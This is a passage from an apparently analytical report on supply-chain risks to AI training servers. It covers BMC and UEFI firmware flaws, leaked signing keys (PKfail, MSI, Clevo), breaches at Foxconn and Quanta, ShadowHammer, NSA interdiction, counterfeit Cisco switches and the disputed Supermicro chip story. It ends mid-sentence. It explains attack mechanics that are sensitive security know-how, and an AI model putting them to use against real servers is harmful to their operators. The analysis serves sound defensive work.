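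The team also used the BMC to get into the server itself. It changed the server's startup process through the BMC's remote keyboard and screen, and reached the operating system without a password. It confirmed that the BMC could turn off secure boot by writing directly to the memory chip that holds the server's boot settings. An operator who relies on secure boot to protect a training server therefore also relies on the BMC.

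NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI in detail, and AMI fixed them and coordinated the release of patches with its customers. NVIDIA also issued its own CVE numbers so that owners of its machines could act sooner. NVIDIA's account includes no dates for the fixes, so readers can learn little from it about how quickly AMI's customers patched their servers.

### How an AMI flaw and its fix passed down the chain

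In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed another flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085. It affected Redfish, an interface for managing servers over a network. MegaRAC could let a BMC's own server use Redfish without a password. To check whether a request came from that server, the BMC relied partly on an address in the request itself. The sender can write any address there, so an outsider could pose as the server and create an administrator account.

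Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 when the interface is open to the internet, and a slightly lower score when an attacker must first get into the management network. The researchers found about 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the public internet. They confirmed the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server sold for AI work, and in emulated firmware for an ASUS server. They checked an ASRock Rack device only by reading its code.

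Eclypsium had reported a very similar flaw in 2023. AMI's patch fixed that flaw, but Eclypsium could not tell whether the new one came from the patch or from a change elsewhere in the code. Eclypsium's earlier findings, in *BMC&C* (2022), were part of a set of five MegaRAC flaws, including a default password that gave full control of the BMC.

SecurityWeek lists ASUS, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the users of AMI's BMC firmware. AMI's patch had to pass through the same companies as the faulty code, and each company had to work out which of its products needed the patch.

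| Date in 2025 | Company or agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March | AMI | Released a patch to manufacturers |
| March 20 | HPE | Published a bulletin for the Cray XD670 |
| March 28 | NetApp | Published an advisory; it still had no fix on April 9 |
| April 25 | GIGABYTE | Listed corrected firmware versions for its servers |
| June 25 | CISA | Added the flaw to its list of those under attack |
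| July 16 | US federal agencies | Deadline to fix affected products or stop using them |

A flaw in AMI's firmware may create a lot of work for AMI's customers. NetApp (2025), a storage company, checked more than a hundred products. Some of its storage appliances had the flaw, while others did not because they ran different BMC firmware, and on April 9 it was still investigating two groups of machines. Until a patch was ready, it told owners of the affected appliances to unplug the BMC's network cable or restrict access to the BMC. According to *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), GIGABYTE needed separate firmware versions for different BMC chips and types of board. TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers* reported fixes for four ASUS motherboards, none of which was the server that Eclypsium had tested.

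Even then, the server's owner has to install the update. Eclypsium notes that this requires downtime, which an operator will want to avoid during a long training run. Manufacturers almost always ship new machines with old firmware, so a server could leave the factory months after AMI's patch and still contain the flaw.

Some repairs take much longer. In June 2025, Eviden was still revising its bulletin on a group of MegaRAC flaws, then at version 2.14, although the first of those flaws had become public in December 2022. Eviden may simply have kept adding new flaws and products, but the revisions give an idea of how much work a single supplier's code can create.

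CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalog because it had evidence that attackers were using it. NIST records the July deadline for federal agencies. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the flaw was the first in a BMC to be added to the catalog. CISA's notice does not identify the attackers or victims, so it is not evidence that anyone used the flaw to steal model weights or reach an AI cluster. Criminals had attacked BMCs before. Moore's history includes ransomware that spread through them in 2018 and malicious software found in HPE's controllers in 2021.

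### PKfail, the test key in finished products

Secure boot uses a hierarchy of keys, with the Platform Key at the top. Its holder can change the lists of programs that the machine will accept or refuse when it starts. An attacker with the private half of this key can add malicious software to the accepted list, and the machine will run it even with secure boot on.

AMI generated Platform Keys for testing and supplied them with its reference firmware. It marked them "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP" and expected each manufacturer to replace them with its own, but many manufacturers shipped the test keys anyway. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports a scan of tens of thousands of firmware images from the major manufacturers, in which more than 10% of the images contained an untrusted Platform Key. Binarly counted almost 900 affected device models and 22 different test keys. The earliest affected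 firmware dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024.

These figures cover desktops and laptops as well as servers, so they do not show how many AI servers had the problem. They also do not show that attackers could break into all 900 models with one key. Binarly found the private half of only one of the 22 keys in public, but AMI had shared test keys with its commercial partners, so people at other companies may have had copies.

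That private key leaked through an ODM, identified in slides by Binarly (2025) as AAeon, a Taiwanese maker of industrial computers. In January 2023, someone published a GitHub repository containing source code for AMI's reference firmware and AAeon's version of it, along with private keys. It stayed public until AMI asked GitHub to remove it that June. The key was in an encrypted file, but the password was only four characters long. TechSpot dated the leak to 2022, but Binarly's account is more specific.

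Binarly suspected that an ODM employee had published the code, but its technical advisory (Binarly, 2024) describes the leak as a data breach at an ODM working with AMI. These descriptions do not establish whether the leak was accidental, deliberate or the work of an outsider. The ODM was only one of the companies at fault. AMI gave the same private key to many customers, AAeon stored it with source code behind a weak password, and the manufacturers of the affected devices did not replace it. If they had replaced it, AAeon's leak would have done little harm to their customers.

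Dell mistakenly left AMI's test key on one of its desktop computers, the XPS 8960, where Binarly found it. On other product lines, Dell had added a small program that replaced AMI's keys with its own. Replacing the keys is one of the small final steps that AMI leaves to the manufacturer, and someone there has to remember it for every product.

Repairing PKfail is harder than fixing an ordinary bug. The manufacturer has to create a new Platform Key and distribute it in an update, and the owner has to install it on each machine. AMI cannot create the key, because it should belong to the manufacturer. Binarly also advises owners to assume that an attacker may already have had access and to replace the lists of accepted and refused programs.

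Publicity did help. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, scanned Binarly's collection again and found that the share of affected devices had been rising until the disclosure in July 2024 and then fell sharply. By May 2025, they had found no affected devices released that year. They suggested that the problem might be gone for good, which may be true of new products, but affected older machines keep the test key until their owners update them.

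The use of test keys in shipped products began before PKfail and continued after it. Dark Reading reported that Binarly had pointed to a similar incident in 2016 involving Lenovo products. Matrosov and Pagani also found that some Supermicro servers used a key marked "DO NOT TRUST" to check the BMC's first start-up program. Supermicro rejected the complaint, saying that the key had not leaked and that it guarded the key as closely as its production keys. Binarly agreed that the key had not leaked but doubted that it was guarded as closely, and the key was still in use in 2025. A test key that only Supermicro holds is much less dangerous than the PKfail key, which AMI gave to many companies.

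Clevo, a Taiwanese ODM best known for laptops, made a worse mistake in 2025 when it left two private keys in a firmware update package that outsiders could download. The keys were for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the firmware before the machine runs it, and Binarly found them in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. A manufacturer burns a fingerprint of the Boot Guard key into the hardware, so it cannot easily replace a leaked key on machines it has already sold. Keys stolen from manufacturers cause the same problem.

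Carelessness is the most natural explanation for PKfail. A spy would have little reason to use a key whose name contains a warning that any curious customer could find. But malice at any particular company is still possible, because an insider who wanted to weaken secure boot would only have had to leave AMI's key in place.

### Findings from 2026

Moore's team at runZero carried out a much broader examination than the earlier ones, collecting 282 versions of management firmware from 40 vendors and using AI models to help search the code. The team confirmed 123 findings and drafted 35 advisories covering eight vendors. It also recorded 396 failed experiments, and most of its leads were wrong. In one month, the work used about 38 billion tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. If examinations keep getting cheaper, researchers and attackers will both find flaws faster, and it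 will be riskier for manufacturers to take a year to fix one.

Moore also scanned the internet and found 83,659 BMCs that anyone could reach, not counting suspected decoys. Of the 40,634 devices that responded to IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers, 59.4% would give a stranger a hash of an account's password, which an attacker could use to try to guess the password offline. Researchers have known about this weakness since 2013. The IPMI specification requires devices to provide this hash, so even a careful manufacturer that follows it includes the weakness. Operators can protect themselves by keeping BMCs off the internet or, where the product allows it, turning IPMI off.

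The new findings include flaws in the brands' own management firmware. runZero's list has HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC alongside AMI MegaRAC and Supermicro, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* added Lenovo and Huawei. *Lights Out*, a runZero post by todb (2026), disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, the open-source alternative that Cloudflare chose after Pantsdown, that let attackers bypass its login or gain extra privileges. But a buyer that builds its own version of OpenBMC can install a fix without waiting for an ODM if it has staff who can do the work.

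Flaw counts from these studies are a poor basis for ranking manufacturers, because researchers look at products they can buy or download and return to ones they already understand. Binarly kept studying Supermicro because it had found a flaw in the first fix. Moore's team tested physical servers from only two vendors, so it could confirm more about their products than about other vendors'. Custom servers for hyperscalers rarely reach an independent laboratory. Comparable studies of Foxconn, Wistron or Inventec servers are hard to find, which may reflect a lack of access as easily as better firmware.

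Pantsdown comes closest to a fair comparison of manufacturers, because many of them had to deal with the same chip flaw at the same time. QCT did worse than Supermicro, IBM, HP and Gigabyte at telling its customers about the flaw. But this was one flaw, and an advisory does not prove that a company fixed every model. Supermicro, which warned its customers about Pantsdown in 2019, later took a year to repair its signature check. A buyer would learn more by asking a manufacturer for its repair times across many flaws than by judging it on one well-known case.

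Some recent flaws affect current AI hardware more directly, including CVE-2025-23337, which Mondoo lists for NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. These machines have a second management computer, the HGX Management Controller, and an attacker with administrator access to the BMC could gain the same access to this controller. The flaw's severity score is only 6.7 because the attacker needs control of the BMC first. But a flaw like CVE-2024-54085 can provide that control on a machine that has it, so a moderate score alone is not a good reason to delay a fix.

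In October 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in the UEFI firmware that starts the main server. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica reported that the flaw had a severity of 9.5 and that most of the world's server vendors use the firmware (carried in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth*, 2026). Harper (2026) reported in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that the flaw was a buffer overflow and that an exploit was already in circulation.

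## Break-ins at hardware manufacturers and what was taken

How much a break-in at a manufacturer matters to a buyer depends on which files the thieves take. A thief who has the manufacturer's source code, board drawings or signing keys can skip much of the work that outside researchers do when they examine a server. Thieves also take personnel files, bids and invoices, most of which would not help anyone attack a server.

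Most publicly known cases involve extortion. The attackers copy files, sometimes encrypt the victim's computers, and then demand money and post samples online to prove what they have. Attackers have reason to exaggerate the theft and companies to play it down, so the samples are often the best evidence of what was taken.

### Foxconn in December 2026

On November 29, 2026, WhiteArmor, an extortion group about two months old, added Foxconn to its leak site. It demanded $15 million in Bitcoin and threatened to publish the stolen files on December 19. On December 1, EconoTimes' *WhiteArmor Demands $15 Million in Bitcoin (BTC) From Foxconn* (2026) put the claimed theft at about 12 GB, including records on more than 205,000 job applicants and 1,546 employees. Two days later, according to news reports, the group was claiming 55 GB.

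Foxconn confirmed on December 2 that attackers had broken into some of its servers. It acknowledged that some of its data had appeared on the dark web, and said its security team had secured the servers and patched the flaws (ThreatRoundup, *Foxconn Confirms Breach as WhiteArmor Demands $15 Million*, 2026). It did not say how the attackers got in or what they took, so it has not confirmed the 55 GB figure or the types of files. A spokesperson told Jones that the company saw no evidence of encryption and expected "no material impact" on its finances (Jones, *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*, 2026).

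BigGo Finance's *Taiwan's Hon Hai Hit by Hackers* (2026) describes the samples as containing names, national ID numbers, phone numbers, home addresses, purchasing approvals and information about internal accounts. Some samples mention sites in Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, so the files probably came from Foxconn's Chinese operations. The descriptions include no server designs, firmware or keys.

On this evidence, Foxconn's workers and applicants are most at risk. But WhiteArmor also claims to have factory access records. Someone who wanted to bribe or threaten a worker on a server production line could use the access records to find out who enters the factory and the personnel files to find out where they live. ThreatRoundup also expects scammers to send suppliers messages that cite details of real bids.

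### Foxconn in May 2026

An attack in May was more serious for AI hardware. It hit Foxconn's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which state and company announcements link to AI servers. Workers arrived on Friday, May 1, to find the Wi-Fi down. According to DysruptionHub's *Foxconn confirms cyberattack after Wisconsin production outage* (2026), one worker said that a manager sent them home about four hours later, and that staff filled in paper timesheets and were told not to log in to computers. The first shift still had no production the following Tuesday.

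Foxconn first described this as a "technical issue". On May 11, a ransomware group called Nitrogen claimed to have 8 terabytes of Foxconn's data in more than 11 million files. The next day, Foxconn said that some of its North American factories had "suffered a cyberattack" and were resuming normal production. It did not name the factories, but the outage makes it very likely that Mount Pleasant was one. A worker there told the television station TMJ4 that the site was "still running pretty slow" and that little production seemed to be under way. Foxconn declined to confirm whether the attackers had taken customer information, according to TechRepublic's *Hackers Claim 11M Files Stolen From Foxconn, Supplier to Apple and Nvidia*.

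BestHub's *Foxconn Factories Hit by Ransomware* reports that analysts who saw the first samples of the files confirmed some Google-related material but found nothing to support the claims about Apple, Dell or NVIDIA. AppleInsider (2026) then obtained a larger sample with more than 30 confidential Apple documents, and judged them genuine from their format and named authors. The documents include drawings of Apple server components from as recently as March 2026.

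The rest of the sample has more to do with AI servers in general:

- NVIDIA specifications for making and handling circuit boards, and files on its eight-GPU HGX systems and the compute trays of its GB200 and GB300 racks
- AMD specifications for the board that carries its MI300X accelerators
- Intel documents on debugging server platforms through JTAG, a connection that lets an engineer stop a processor and read or change what it holds
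- board designs for an HPE server and a test document for a Google one

AppleInsider reasonably expected the leak to do Apple little commercial harm, since rack dimensions and bracket drawings are of little use to anyone without an Apple server. An attacker interested in AI data centers would care more about the NVIDIA and Intel files. Hiding an extra component on a board, for example, requires knowing where the signals run and where another part would look normal. BestHub's analysts also warned that attackers could use leaked designs to find unknown flaws, and that counterfeiters could copy parts. However, NVIDIA has to share such documents with many partners, so a capable spy agency may already have had copies.

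The published sample does not appear to contain firmware source code or signing keys, but it is a tiny part of what Nitrogen claims to have, and Nitrogen chose what to show. Alex Holden of the security company Hold Security told TMJ4 that the breach seemed "localized" given the amount of data. But the sample includes documents from Foxconn's business in Houston, and AppleInsider suggested that the attackers might have reached other factories' files through email or shared servers.

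The outage does not show whether the attackers could have altered servers while they were inside. They may have disabled computers that the production lines need, or Foxconn may have switched those computers off to stop the attack from spreading. Either would stop production without giving the attackers access to the stations that load firmware. Foxconn has not said publicly whether the attackers reached those stations, and a customer who received servers from Mount Pleasant around that time has good reason to ask.

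Foxconn had faced extortion before. In 2020, a group called DoppelPaymer attacked its plant in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. The group said it had encrypted 1,200 to 1,400 servers, stolen 100 GB of files and destroyed 20 to 30 terabytes of backups, according to IT Pro's *Apple supplier Foxconn hit by £25.5m ransomware attack*. Another gang, LockBit, disrupted a Foxconn factory in Tijuana in 2022 and attacked the company's semiconductor business in 2024, according to DysruptionHub and Greig's *Foxconn confirms cyberattack impacting North American factories*. These attacks show that Foxconn's customers should plan for more of them, but not that one weakness went unrepaired, since they hit different parts of a very large company.

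### Quanta and stolen customer designs

In April 2021, the ransomware group REvil said it had broken into Quanta, which builds Apple laptops as well as servers. The group reportedly demanded $50 million. When Quanta did not pay, REvil published drawings of unreleased MacBooks on the day of an Apple product launch and told Apple to buy the files back by May 1.

Quanta confirmed an attack on a small number of its servers and reported no material impact on its business. It did not publish a list of what was stolen. The best confirmation that the stolen drawings were real came that October, when Apple released MacBook Pros with the HDMI port, card slot and magnetic charger they showed. By then, REvil had removed the Apple files from its site, and neither Apple nor Quanta had publicly explained why.

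The files that became public were laptop drawings, and no Quanta server firmware or signing keys are known to have leaked, although the case is often cited as evidence of the danger of relying on server ODMs. It does show how a supplier's breach can affect customers, since Apple faced a ransom demand for its own designs even though its network was intact.

In November 2020, DoppelPaymer reportedly demanded about $17 million from Compal, a Taiwanese ODM that builds servers but is known mainly for laptops. Compal admitted to an "abnormality" in its office systems but denied that anyone was blackmailing it. In August 2021, the group RansomEXX claimed to have 112 GB of files from Gigabyte, which makes server boards and GPU servers. The files it showed included confidential documents from Intel, AMD and AMI. Gigabyte confirmed an attack on a small number of servers.

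The problem extends beyond Taiwan and server makers, because any manufacturer that builds for several brands has to store their designs. According to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *International Threats* (2026), an extortion group claimed in 2026 to have 630 GB of files from the Indian manufacturer Tata Electronics, and researchers found what looked like confidential Apple and Tesla documents among them.

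### MSI and stolen signing keys

In April 2023, a group called Money Message claimed to have stolen about 1.5 terabytes of data, including source code and private keys, from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops, motherboards and some servers. The group demanded $4 million. MSI confirmed an attack on part of its systems, said it expected no significant financial impact, and told customers to download firmware only from its official website.

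The group began publishing the files in May. Binarly examined them and found firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for more than 100. Intel pointed out that manufacturers generate their own Boot Guard keys, so the leak did not include any of Intel's.

An attacker with both keys for a product could pass off altered firmware as an official MSI update and get it past the Boot Guard check at start-up. MSI could not simply replace the Boot Guard keys on laptops it had already sold, and Clevo had the same problem after its leak two years later.

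The attacker still has to get the altered firmware onto a machine, whether by tricking the owner into installing it, taking over the operating system first, or getting hold of the machine during shipping or repair. Following MSI's advice to use only its official website blocks the first route but not the others. No attack using the leaked keys seems to have become public. The products on Binarly's list were mostly laptops, so the leak is better evidence of how a manufacturer stored its keys than of the security of any particular AI server.

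### ShadowHammer and ASUS's own updates

In 2018, intruders sent their own software to customers through ASUS, the Taiwanese computer maker. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the operation in January 2019, named it ShadowHammer and made it public that March.

ASUS installed its Live Update program on most of its computers to fetch new drivers and firmware. The intruders took a genuine 2015 copy of the program, added malicious code, signed it with ASUS's own certificates and placed it on ASUS's official update servers. From about June to November 2018, customers' computers downloaded it as a normal update. Because the signature was valid and the file came from ASUS's servers, owners had no reason to suspect it and most antivirus programs did not flag it.

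The added code read the unique address of the computer's network card, hashed it and compared the result with a list inside the program. On most machines, it found no match and did nothing more. If it did find a match, it contacted a server that the attackers controlled and requested a second program.

More than 57,000 of Kaspersky's customers had installed the altered update. Kaspersky estimated that the update had reached over a million computers, while the security company Symantec counted at least 13,000 among its customers. The target lists in the samples Kaspersky collected contained only about 600 network addresses. If the estimate of a million is right, the attackers targeted fewer than one in a thousand of the computers they reached. The number of targets may have been even smaller, since some computers have more than one network address.

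The attackers had shut down their server by the time Kaspersky found the first program, so nobody outside the operation is known to have seen the second. It is also not known who owned the 600 or so addresses or why the attackers chose them. ASUS said that only a small number of devices were affected and that it had strengthened its servers. It also released a clean version with extra checks.

Kaspersky's researchers noticed that the attackers had reused one old program each time, and concluded that the attackers could probably get files signed but had not reached the system where ASUS builds new software. Control of the build system would have been worse, because ASUS would have unknowingly signed any malicious code added there as part of an official release.

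ShadowHammer's malicious code was ordinary Windows software that an owner could remove. A server version would have to go through BMC or UEFI updates, which operators often test first and install by hand. Testing might not help much, though, because a test machine whose address is not on the target list would show nothing unusual.

### Which thefts let an attacker alter products

These cases suggest a rough ranking, from the least to the most dangerous for someone who buys servers.

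| What the attacker gets | What it is good for | Does it allow altered products? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee and supplier records | Fraud, fake emails, recruiting an insider | No | Foxconn, December 2026 |
| Customers' board designs | Planning a hardware implant, counterfeiting, finding weak points | No, the attacker also needs access to the hardware | Foxconn, May 2026; Quanta |
| Firmware source code | Finding flaws more quickly | No, but it helps attack machines already in use | Intel's Alder Lake code, 2022 |
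| Signing keys | Making altered firmware that machines accept | Yes, if the attacker can deliver it | MSI |
| Control of signing, build or update systems | Sending altered software as the maker's own | Yes, to many customers at once | ASUS |

How much stolen source code helps attackers is debatable. In October 2022, someone published about 6 GB of firmware code for Intel's Alder Lake processors. The files seemed to come from LC Future Center, a Chinese ODM that designs laptops for Lenovo. Intel confirmed that the code was its own but did not expect the leak to reveal new flaws, because the company does not rely on secrecy for security. This is a fair point about well-written code, but it is less reassuring for firmware like AMI's BMC software, which NVIDIA's researchers broke into without the source code. As AI models get better at reading compiled firmware, attackers will gain less from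 stealing source code.

Stolen source code can also contain keys. A researcher found a private Boot Guard key in the Alder Lake files, and the test key behind PKfail leaked in the same way. A company that reports losing only source code should check it for keys.

The ranking can also depend on the buyer. A hyperscaler that builds its own firmware and uses its own keys has little to fear from the theft of an ODM's firmware keys, but the theft of its board designs could do it serious harm. A small cloud company that installs whatever firmware the manufacturer publishes has much more to fear from stolen keys than from stolen designs. Employee records could matter more than their rank in the table suggests if they identify the engineer who runs the signing server.

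### What the manufacturers say about their defenses

Foxconn described its defenses in July 2026, two months after the Wisconsin outage. Lee (2026), in *AI era accelerates Foxconn's shift to global 24-hour cybersecurity coverage*, reported that the company was using AI and had coordinated its security teams across Asia, Europe and the Americas so it can monitor its networks around the clock. Wei-Bin Lee, its chief information security officer at the time, said that Foxconn's global presence makes it a prime target.

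A security team that is on duty when an attack starts can limit the damage. December's attackers apparently did not encrypt anything, which is consistent with either a quick response or a group that never meant to encrypt. ThreatRoundup notes that WhiteArmor's attack on the shipping company Maersk also looked like data theft. Foxconn has not published the figures that would help a customer judge its defenses, such as how long intruders stay in its network before someone notices them.

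On November 12, 2026, Foxconn gave Wei-Bin Lee's security role to Wu Fu-Mei, its chief compliance officer and a former deputy head of Taiwan's Investigation Bureau. Hon Hai's *Change of the company's CISO and CGO* attributes the change to organizational planning. WhiteArmor did not name Foxconn until more than two weeks later, so the change was probably not a response to that attack becoming public. Wu also became head of corporate governance that day, which is a lot for one person to run alongside security at a company this size.

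*Taiwan manufacturers advance OT security under supply chain pressure* (Jing, 2026) reports that Taiwanese manufacturers in general are ahead of other industries in protecting their factory systems because foreign customers audit them. This fits earlier evidence from Cloudflare and Wiwynn that ODMs respond to customer demands. However, an audit of factory networks may not cover product firmware or where the company keeps its signing keys.

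Foxconn, Quanta and MSI all reported some version of "no material impact", a phrase that concerns the manufacturer's own finances. Foxconn's revenue in 2025 was $258.3 billion, or about $29 million an hour, so paying WhiteArmor's full demand would cost it about half an hour of revenue. Thieves could take every customer design Foxconn holds, and it could still truthfully report no material impact that quarter, because its customers would bear most of the harm.

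### Attacks that nobody announces

The public learns about many extortion attacks because extortionists need publicity, whereas spies want to keep their break-ins secret. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a hacking group with links to China had been inside the network of the chip designer NXP from late 2017 until early 2020 and had looked for chip designs. The public found out more than three years after NXP did, and the company said the theft had caused no material damage. ShadowHammer might also have stayed secret if Kaspersky had not discovered it.

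The known break-ins at ODMs are therefore a poor sample. They make criminals look like the main threat and provide little evidence of how often intelligence services get in. They also overrepresent companies that refuse to pay ransoms, since a gang usually publishes those companies' files and may keep quiet about the others. A manufacturer with no reported breach may have excellent security, may have paid, or may not have noticed a break-in. Comparing manufacturers by number of incidents would be especially unfair to Foxconn, which has far more factories to attack than its competitors.

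Ransom gangs and government hackers can exploit the same weakness in a manufacturer's network. If Nitrogen could copy files about NVIDIA's compute trays, a government's hackers probably could have too, and they would have had no reason to shut down the factory or tell anyone. They might also have tried to change the firmware waiting to be installed, which would earn a ransom gang little money.

None of the reports on Foxconn, Quanta or MSI describes an altered product. Attackers did alter an ASUS program, as Kaspersky proved by finding the altered version on customers' computers.

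## Hardware altered before delivery: proven and disputed cases

Allegations of hardware tampering often lack evidence comparable to Kaspersky's copies of the altered ASUS program. Official documents and court records confirm that spies and criminals have altered network equipment before it reached customers. The most famous allegation about servers, which Bloomberg published in 2018, remains unproven.

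### A scale of proof

A scale with four grades, from strongest to weakest, makes these cases easier to compare:

- **Physical sample examined publicly:** someone took the altered device apart and published the findings, so others can check them.
- **Official document or court finding:** an authority recorded its own actions, or a court accepted the facts.
- **Named witness:** a person who gives a name describes what he or she saw.
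- **Anonymous sources only:** readers have to trust whoever passes the claim on.

The grades measure how well outsiders can check a claim, not how likely it is, so a claim from anonymous sources may still be true. The grade for any government's accusation against a foreign company depends on the evidence that government offers. A named person's secondhand account ranks only slightly above an anonymous one.

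### How the NSA altered equipment in transit

In June 2010, a department head at the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote an article for colleagues about tampering with equipment on its way to customers. It became public in May 2014, when the journalist Glenn Greenwald released a book based on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014).

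*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, a 2010 NSA article, describes how the agency intercepts shipments of servers or routers and diverts them to a secret location. There, staff install "beacon implants", which later contact the NSA and give it a way into the customer's network. The staff then repackage the equipment and send it on to the original address. The article calls such operations some of the most productive by the agency's hacking unit. One photograph shows staff carefully opening a package, which Engadget identified as a Cisco router.

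The article also describes a beacon that the NSA planted in equipment for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which was building its internet backbone. The beacon contacted the agency several months later, and the NSA then discovered that a mobile phone network used the same backbone. It could automatically copy call records, including the callers' locations, and gained access to the content of some calls. The first published version left out the Syrian customer's name, but Der Spiegel published a fuller one in January 2015, as Schneier (2015) noted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*.

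The evidence for this case is an official document, the second-highest grade. It is a good one because its author was describing the agency's own work to colleagues and had no reason to invent a method they could ask about. But it leaves out many technical details. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* reports that the company's review found no information about specific Cisco products or how the implants worked.

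A second photograph shows a "load station" implanting a beacon. The name suggests that staff loaded software onto the device rather than soldering a chip to it. If so, someone who opened the router and compared its parts with those of an unaltered one might have seen nothing wrong.

The tampering happened in transit, so neither Cisco nor any ODM was at fault. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and Cisco began shipping some equipment to decoy addresses. A decoy address can help because interceptors need to know which box is going to their target. It would be harder to hide the destination of several hundred AI racks, since few sites can house them.

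### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

In fall 2019, an IT company noticed that some of its network switches had stopped working after a software upgrade. It later came to suspect that they were counterfeits of Cisco's Catalyst 2960-X, and asked F-Secure, a Finnish security company, to find out whether they contained a backdoor.

F-Secure's hardware team examined two versions of the counterfeit and published its findings in *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020). According to F-Secure's *Hunting for backdoors in counterfeit Cisco devices* (2020), the counterfeiters designed both versions to bypass the checks a Cisco device runs on its own components. TechCentral.ie's *Counterfeit Cisco switches raise network security alarms* (2020) reported that one version used what F-Secure believed was a previously unknown software flaw to undermine secure boot.

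The claim that the switches were fakes built to defeat Cisco's checks gets the highest grade, because a named researcher examined real samples and published the results. F-Secure was more cautious about backdoors, concluding "with a reasonable level of confidence" that there were none. F-Secure's *The Fake Cisco* explains that ruling out a backdoor takes considerable technical work. An examiner who finds none may still have missed one.

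The counterfeiters apparently wanted only to sell cheap switches as expensive ones. To do so, they had to make the switches run code the maker had not approved, which a spy would also need to do. A device that can run pirated software this way can run spying code just as easily. The buyer noticed the fakes only because an upgrade broke them, and better fakes would have kept working.

Onur Aksoy, a Florida resident, sold fake Cisco equipment from China and Hong Kong through at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. He pleaded guilty in June 2023, and a federal judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024) describes the equipment as mostly older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of them used or discarded, that counterfeiters in China had modified to look like newer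 models. The counterfeiters often added pirated software and extra components, including some that defeated Cisco's license and authenticity checks, and packed the devices in fake Cisco boxes.

Aksoy's businesses took in more than $100 million and imported tens of thousands of devices. Investigators found many of them in sensitive government systems, including classified information systems and platforms supporting the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighter jets. The Justice Department describes failures, malfunctions and damaged networks, but does not report any spying.

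Customs officers seized about 180 of his shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop. He answered some of the letters with forged documents and often reordered from a supplier whose goods customs had just seized. His Chinese partners split the orders into smaller parcels, and he had them delivered to fake addresses in Ohio.

Aksoy's guilty plea gives the case the second-highest grade. The counterfeiters altered the devices after Cisco had sold the originals, and the fakes reached customers through resale, so Cisco's own manufacturers had no part in it. Delivering the altered devices took little skill, which is worrying for buyers of AI hardware. If a fraudster with online storefronts could get them into military systems, an intelligence service could probably use the same route, especially while buyers who cannot get GPU servers from the manufacturer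 are looking elsewhere.

### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to detect diversions to China. The story, which The Nation (Thailand) carried as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the practice. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with NVIDIA and AMD chips. Crouse (2025) reported in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

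On the scale, the tracker claim ranks as one from anonymous sources only. It is still easy to believe, because the method needs no unusual technology and the authorities had an obvious purpose, to build cases against smugglers. US law enforcement has also used trackers this way for decades (Fortune, 2025). An official document or a photograph of a tracker with a known history would raise the grade.

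The sources did not know who had placed the trackers or at what stage. They thought the Commerce Department's export control bureau was probably responsible, perhaps with Homeland Security Investigations or the FBI, according to The American Bazaar. Officials could have added the trackers in a warehouse after the servers left the factory, or with help from a seller. Nothing in the reports suggests that an ODM was at fault.

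A tracker reports a server's location and does not by itself give anyone access to the model weights, so it is not a hardware implant in the usual sense. But whoever puts a tracker inside a server has opened the case and could have added something else. An honest buyer who finds a tracker has good reason to examine the rest of the machine.

### What Bloomberg alleged about Supermicro in 2018

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards sold by Supermicro. According to a summary of the report, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018), the chips were added during manufacturing in China. Almost 30 companies supposedly received altered equipment, including Apple and Amazon, which Bloomberg said had both found the chips in 2015.

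Some of the boards were in servers from Elemental, a video-compression equipment maker that Amazon bought that year. According to *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018), the chip could subvert a server's operating system and contact computers that China controlled. The attackers could then copy data, including encryption keys, or attack other machines on the same network.

Supermicro designed the boards, but contractors in China made nearly all of them, according to a passage of the story quoted by the security journalist Brian Krebs (2018). If the story is true, the tampering took place at Supermicro's sub-tier suppliers. Supermicro would be at fault for missing it, but would not necessarily have taken part.

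Bloomberg gave few technical details, but it published a picture of the supposed chip and an animation of its place on a board. In *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, used both to work out how such an attack could succeed.

The pictured chip was about 1 by 2 millimeters and had six metal contacts. In the animation it occupied an unused space between the BMC and the memory chip that probably held the BMC's firmware. Four wires connect two such chips, so six contacts would be enough for those wires plus power. Markettos suggested the following sequence:

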